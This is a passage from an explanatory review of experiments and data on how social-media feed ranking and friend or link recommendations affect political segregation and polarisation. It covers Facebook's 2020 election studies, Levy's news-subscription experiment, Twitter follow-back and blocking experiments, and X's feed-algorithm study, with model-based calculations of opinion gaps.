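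A made-up example shows how this could create a false increase. Suppose half of the available stories are on two partisan websites, each read only by its own side. The other half are on a video site where each side sees only its own stories. Segregation by story is 1, but segregation by website is 0.50 because both sides use the video site. If ranking then halves the number of posts that link to the video site, segregation by website rises to 0.67, although each story still reaches only one side. Messing suggests that lower rankings for sites with mixed content may explain the discrepancy.

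In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer noted that, in the story-level data, segregation increased after ranking for posts by users and pages but fell sharply for posts in groups. They also noted that the audiences of individual stories became more polarised after ranking. The average ideology of a story's audience was more often far from the centre, and the distribution of these averages had a peak on each side.

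The story-level figures are the better guide to what people saw, and according to the 2023 paper, website data understate segregation. The story-level figures don't support a general claim that ranking separated liberals from conservatives in 2020. The results for users and pages are compatible with ranking having an effect on content from users and pages, roughly in line with the 2015 study, but the two sides disagree about the size of that effect.

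In the later study, according to Messing, liberals saw far more opposing content in 2020 than in the earlier data, and conservatives saw less. Ranking seemed to show both groups more liberal content than their networks shared, so it reduced exposure to opposing content for liberals and increased it for conservatives. A single figure for the algorithm's overall effect would hide this difference between the groups.

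Both studies start with the posts available from a user's existing friends, pages and groups. Facebook's recommenders helped build those networks, so even perfect data on feed ranking would miss part of the company's influence. Messing makes this point about "People You May Know", and the 2023 paper makes a similar one in its supplement.

### Access to platform data

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic had access to individual users' data because they worked with or for Facebook. Outside researchers have mostly had more limited data. Social Science One, a partnership between academics and Facebook, released a dataset that counts how often users saw and clicked on widely shared links. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) used it to track ideological segregation. Facebook added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Messing, the project's technical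 lead at Facebook, came to think this method was unsuitable for ground-breaking research.

For the 2020 election project, outside academics instead worked with Facebook's researchers. Messing had argued for this arrangement, and for registering analyses in advance so that the company could not influence which results were published. The collaboration gave the academics much better data, but only on the systems and period the project covered.

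Twitter published source code for its feed and friend recommenders in March 2023, but Duskin and colleagues note that it withheld the trained models and key parameters. Without them, outsiders can read how the system combines its inputs but can't calculate whom it would suggest. Researchers can collect donated data, like those from the French volunteers, without the company's permission. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and the browser extension did not record what the volunteers saw in X's phone app.

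Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give qualifying researchers access to public data. It also allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request internal data for work on systemic risks in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the act that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

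Researchers could use a platform's internal records of which accounts it suggested, and which suggestions users accepted, to measure how often recommended ties cross between groups. Those records would not contain users' opinions, so researchers would also need to survey the same people repeatedly to see whether the gap changed.

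## Field experiments that changed feeds or connections

Field experiments combine records of what a platform shows its users with surveys of those users. Researchers change the feeds or contacts of randomly chosen users, leave other users alone, and later compare the two groups. Because the users are chosen at random, the comparison isn't skewed by differences between people who would and wouldn't have chosen the change themselves.

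These experiments measure which posts people see, whom they follow, what they think about issues, and how much they dislike the opposing political group (affective polarisation). Only comparing the two sides' opinions on issues can show whether the gap between them has changed, because people can come to dislike their opponents less without agreeing with them more.

### Following a political opponent

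Users can turn down link recommendations, so the effect depends on which ones they accept. For *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues created eight Twitter accounts that looked like ordinary supporters of the Democrats or the Republicans. They randomly chose which account would follow each of 842 users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News.

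Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5), which implies rates of about 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans showed this preference about equally. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter blocked their accounts from following anyone new after two days.

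Users can also block an account, which prevents any later tie with it. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, ran two more experiments of this kind, with about 2,000 and 4,000 users. Both confirmed the preference for one's own party. The second also included politically neutral accounts, and its results imply the following approximate rates:

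| Account that followed the user | Followed back | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Own party | 17% | 2% |
| Neutral | 12% | 2% |
| Opposing party | 4% | 9% |

Users were about twice as likely to block a political opponent as to follow one back. Democrats blocked opponents more often than Republicans did. In a follow-up survey, people said a key reason for blocking was that they didn't want to see anything the account posted.

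With preferences this strong, users can form mostly same-group ties even when a platform recommends both groups equally. If it suggests equal numbers of allies and opponents, and users are three times as likely to accept an ally as an opponent, only 25% of new ties cross between the groups. In the network of 200 people used earlier, where a quarter of existing ties are cross-group, that share is just enough to keep the gap from widening if attention is fixed. If opponents make up 40% of the suggestions, only 18% of new ties cross and the gap widens.

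These rates may not apply to link recommendations, because following back a stranger is different from accepting a platform's suggestion. The users were also more politically active than most. Neither paper measured opinions, so their evidence about the gap is indirect and limited to the ties people form. In Technology Networks' *How Partisan Politics Leads to Echo Chambers on Social Media*, David Rand, a co-author of both papers, says friend suggestions would have to actively counter people's preferences, and that it is unclear whether cross-party ties reduce polarisation.

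### Subscribing to the other side's news

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) measured what happens to people's opinions after they accept a suggestion to follow news outlets from the other political side. Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in February and March 2018. A random third were offered subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets on Facebook, another third were offered conservative outlets, and the rest got no offer. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, without being paid to. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2021.

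A subscription to an outlet is a one-way tie, and Facebook often suggests pages to its users. The experiment is therefore fairly close to a test of link recommendation, except that the new contacts are news organisations.

The offers changed what people read. Over the next two weeks, people offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites 79% more often than the control group, or about three visits instead of 1.7. Across all the news sites participants visited, the difference in slant between the two offer groups was 14% of the usual difference between liberals and conservatives.

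Political opinions hardly changed. Levy combined twenty questions about issues and politicians in the news into a liberal-to-conservative index. The two offers led to a difference of 0.005 standard deviations on this index, which was not statistically significant. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.8% of the difference between liberals and conservatives. If both sides respond alike, offering each side its opponents' outlets instead of its own would narrow that difference by at most about 1.6%. The limit would be roughly twice as high for people who subscribed.

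Affective polarisation was slightly lower, by 0.03 standard deviations, among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered congenial ones. For people who subscribed because of the offer, the estimated difference was 0.06 standard deviations. Levy suggests that participants learned some of the other side's arguments and so understood its positions better, but did not find the arguments important enough to change their own minds.

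Levy found no evidence of the backlash that Bail and colleagues had reported on Twitter. Bail and colleagues paid their participants and checked that they had read the posts, whereas Levy's participants could ignore an outlet or unsubscribe, so those who would have reacted badly may have read little of what the outlet posted.

Facebook also gave the new ties unequal weight. Over two weeks, offering a participant congenial outlets added 64 posts from those outlets to their feed, while offering opposing outlets added 31. Participants offered opposing outlets subscribed to fewer of them and used Facebook somewhat less, but the largest part of the difference came from the algorithm, which showed fewer posts from opposing outlets even to people who had subscribed. The theorems on added links usually give every accepted tie the same weight, so they may overstate the effect of cross-group recommendations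 if feed ranking hides the new contact's posts.

### Two changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

Academics and Facebook's parent company, Meta, also ran joint experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of randomly chosen users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The study included 23,377 people who answered at least one survey after the election.

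| Source of the posts people saw | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither like-minded nor opposing | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Sources in the middle filled more of the freed space than opponents did. People with the changed feed also saw slightly less uncivil content. They interacted with fewer like-minded posts in total, but they were more likely to interact with each one they saw.

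Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and positions on issues. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth was a 0.056 standard deviation increase in the partisanship of people's votes and views of candidates, but it was not statistically significant. They can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

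This experiment is directly relevant to the gap between groups because it measured whether people's issue positions moved towards or away from those typical of their own side. A small standardised effect may not be a negligible change in the gap. If the two sides' averages were two standard deviations apart and each side moved 0.1 standard deviations towards the other, the gap would narrow by a tenth.

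Suppose that, in a simple Friedkin-Johnsen model, everyone has a total tie weight of 20, divided among allies, neutral contacts and opponents in the same proportions as the normal feed. If Facebook were people's only source of influence, changing a few people's feeds as in the table would narrow the gap between those on opposite sides by about 24%. With an initial gap of two standard deviations, each side would move by 0.24 standard deviations, which the experiment rules out.

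If Facebook supplied only a tenth of the influence on people, each side would move by about 0.02 standard deviations, a shift the experiment can't rule out. Nyhan and colleagues explain their result similarly. Social media are a small part of most people's information, and only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political.

To test the ranking algorithm as a whole, the project also gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the election (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). According to a summary of the same title by IDDP, a research institute (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably.

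In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that the comparison with the normal algorithm was misleading. Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm shows less misinformation than a chronological feed.

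The objection mainly concerns exposure to misinformation. The random assignment still gives a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. But the finding of no effect on attitudes might not hold for Facebook's usual algorithm. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran over the same period, so its results also come partly from a feed under emergency measures.

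### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Switching to a chronological feed may not undo the effects of having used an algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching in both directions. The researchers recruited active US users of X in July 2023 and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For you" or the chronological "Following", for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

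The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the main results. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin attitudes.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
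| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All of these attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | 0.01 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on moved opinions to the right on average, but an equal shift on both sides would leave the gap between them unchanged.

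When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This would widen the gap between Democrats and everyone else. If Democrats made up half the sample and did not move, an average shift of 0.12 would mean that the others moved by 0.24 and the gap grew by 0.24. But the sample was too small to test differences between parties reliably.

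The effect on opinions also doesn't fit a simple filter bubble, because the algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed did (9.3% of political content, compared with 5.4%). For Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm also promoted political activists and showed far fewer posts from news organisations.

In the experiment, users who switched to the algorithm also became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). The effect was especially clear for accounts of conservative activists. Following of liberal accounts did not change significantly. The "For you" feed includes posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, so it works partly as a link recommender.

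These new ties continued to affect what people saw even without the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). This is direct evidence for one step in the simulated feedback between feeds and networks.

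People still followed the accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, which could also explain why switching it off had no effect, both on X and in the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation: people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the difference, but the two groups may still differ in personality. People who leave a platform entirely also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, and Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook for a time in a 2018 experiment became less politically polarised.

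### Hostile posts and dislike of opponents

A platform can also rank posts by their tone instead of their source. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the "For You" feeds of Democrats and Republicans on X. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

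The researchers recruited participants between 7 July and 14 August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the experiment. It consisted of three days of normal use followed by seven days of reranking. In one part, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feeds of a random subset. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Each part had its own control group.

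Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table gives the differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals, as reported in the 2024 preprint. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

| Change to the feed | Rating in the feed during the experiment | Rating in a survey afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
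| More hostile posts | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the difference in the later ratings to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. They do not show that the difference would last three years, or even several weeks. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they used the feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey. Neither change to the feed had a significant effect on engagement.

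Participants' feelings changed by similar amounts in the two parts of the experiment, even though those in the first part saw 91% less hostile content than their control group and those in the second saw 23% more. But the confidence intervals are wide enough that the two effects could still differ considerably in size.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested other ranking algorithms for longer and on more platforms. Its organisers chose five new algorithms through a competition. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a browser extension could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The experiment randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to one of the five algorithms or to a control group.

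The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports an improvement on a prespecified index of outcomes. The claim about engagement holds only for the average across platforms. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that engagement rose on X but fell on the other two platforms, and quotes Jonathan Stray, who worked on the project, as saying that the team doesn't know why. A platform that lost engagement might not want to adopt the new ranking.

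These experiments on tone matter more for affective polarisation than for the group gap. Piccardi and colleagues did not measure whether Democrats and Republicans came to agree more on issues, and an improvement on a combined index doesn't show that they did. Dislike might still affect the gap later if people give less weight to the opinions of opponents they dislike. Another experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, detected no change over eight weeks in how extreme participants' attitudes on issues were.

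### Changing a few feeds or everyone's

Most of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. The participants' friends kept their old feeds, so the friends' opinions hardly changed. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people would also respond to the changed opinions of their contacts.

The difference can be large in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The next table uses the network of 200 people with innate opinions of 1 or −1, each with a total tie weight of 20. One unit of attention moves from allies to opponents, either for a few people on each side or for everyone.

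| Attention to opponents, out of 20 | Gap before | Gap between treated people if only a few are treated | Gap if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| From 5 to 6 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In the first row, an experiment on a few people would find that the gap narrows by 10%, while the same change for everyone would narrow it by 40%. The groups have little contact, so people listen mainly to allies. In the experiment, the allies' opinions stay the same, which limits how far each participant's opinion shifts. When everyone gets the change, the allies' opinions shift too.

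An experiment on individuals could also overstate the effect of a platform-wide change. Levy notes that if Facebook drastically changed its feed, people might use other platforms instead. If hostile posts reached fewer readers, some people might write milder posts, while others might find new ways to attract attention. An experiment that gave the new feed to only a small fraction of readers would not capture either response.

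Researchers could measure some of these effects by giving whole clusters of connected users the same feed change. Most of a participant's contacts would then get the change too, and their opinions could reinforce one another. But if each cluster contained only one opinion group, the platform would have few opponents' posts to show its members, so the clusters would have to include people from both sides, who may have few ties with each other.

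### Slow effects and opposite reactions

Experiments that last weeks can also miss a gradual change in the network. In an earlier example, each person in a 200-person network replaced four of their 20 ties, mostly dropping opponents and getting suggestions based on shared contacts, and the gap between opinion groups widened by 17%. If those replacements happened evenly over a year, the gap would widen by only about 2% in the first seven weeks. An experiment that changed only a few people's suggestions would find an even smaller increase.

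Some ties on X changed within seven weeks, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted six months. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their treatment worked differently for people who had joined Facebook earlier. This is weak evidence about long-term exposure, because nobody in their experiment had the changed feed for longer than three months, and the experiment did not vary what people had seen in earlier years. Nyhan and colleagues recommend longer experiments and experiments on new users.

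An average effect of zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Nyhan and colleagues checked for this by comparing people with different ideologies, levels of political knowledge and earlier exposure, among other characteristics. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Levy also found no evidence that the effect of the offers depended on people's ideology.

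Subgroup tests can only find differences related to something the researchers measured. Opposite reactions would also spread opinions out, but only slightly. If a random half of the people with a changed feed moved 0.2 standard deviations in one direction and the other half moved equally far in the other, the standard deviation would rise by 2%, which even an experiment with 23,377 people could barely detect. If these opposite reactions were equally common on both sides, the gap would stay the same, but some people would have become noticeably more extreme.

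### Randomised link recommendations

None of these experiments randomised a platform's own friend suggestions and then measured how far apart two opinion groups were. Mosleh, Martel and their colleagues randomised who approached a user but did not measure opinions. Levy measured opinions, but after randomly suggesting news outlets rather than friends. X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts but also changed the rest of their feeds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new ties on opinions from that of the other posts.

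Large experiments on friend suggestions are feasible. LinkedIn randomly varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for more than 20 million users between 2015 and 2019. Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues used the data in a 2022 *Science* paper on how new ties help people find jobs. A similar experiment on political opinions could vary the share of suggestions from the opposing opinion group. Researchers would need to record which suggestions people accepted and how often their feeds then showed posts from the new contacts, and to survey both groups' opinions on issues before and after the change.
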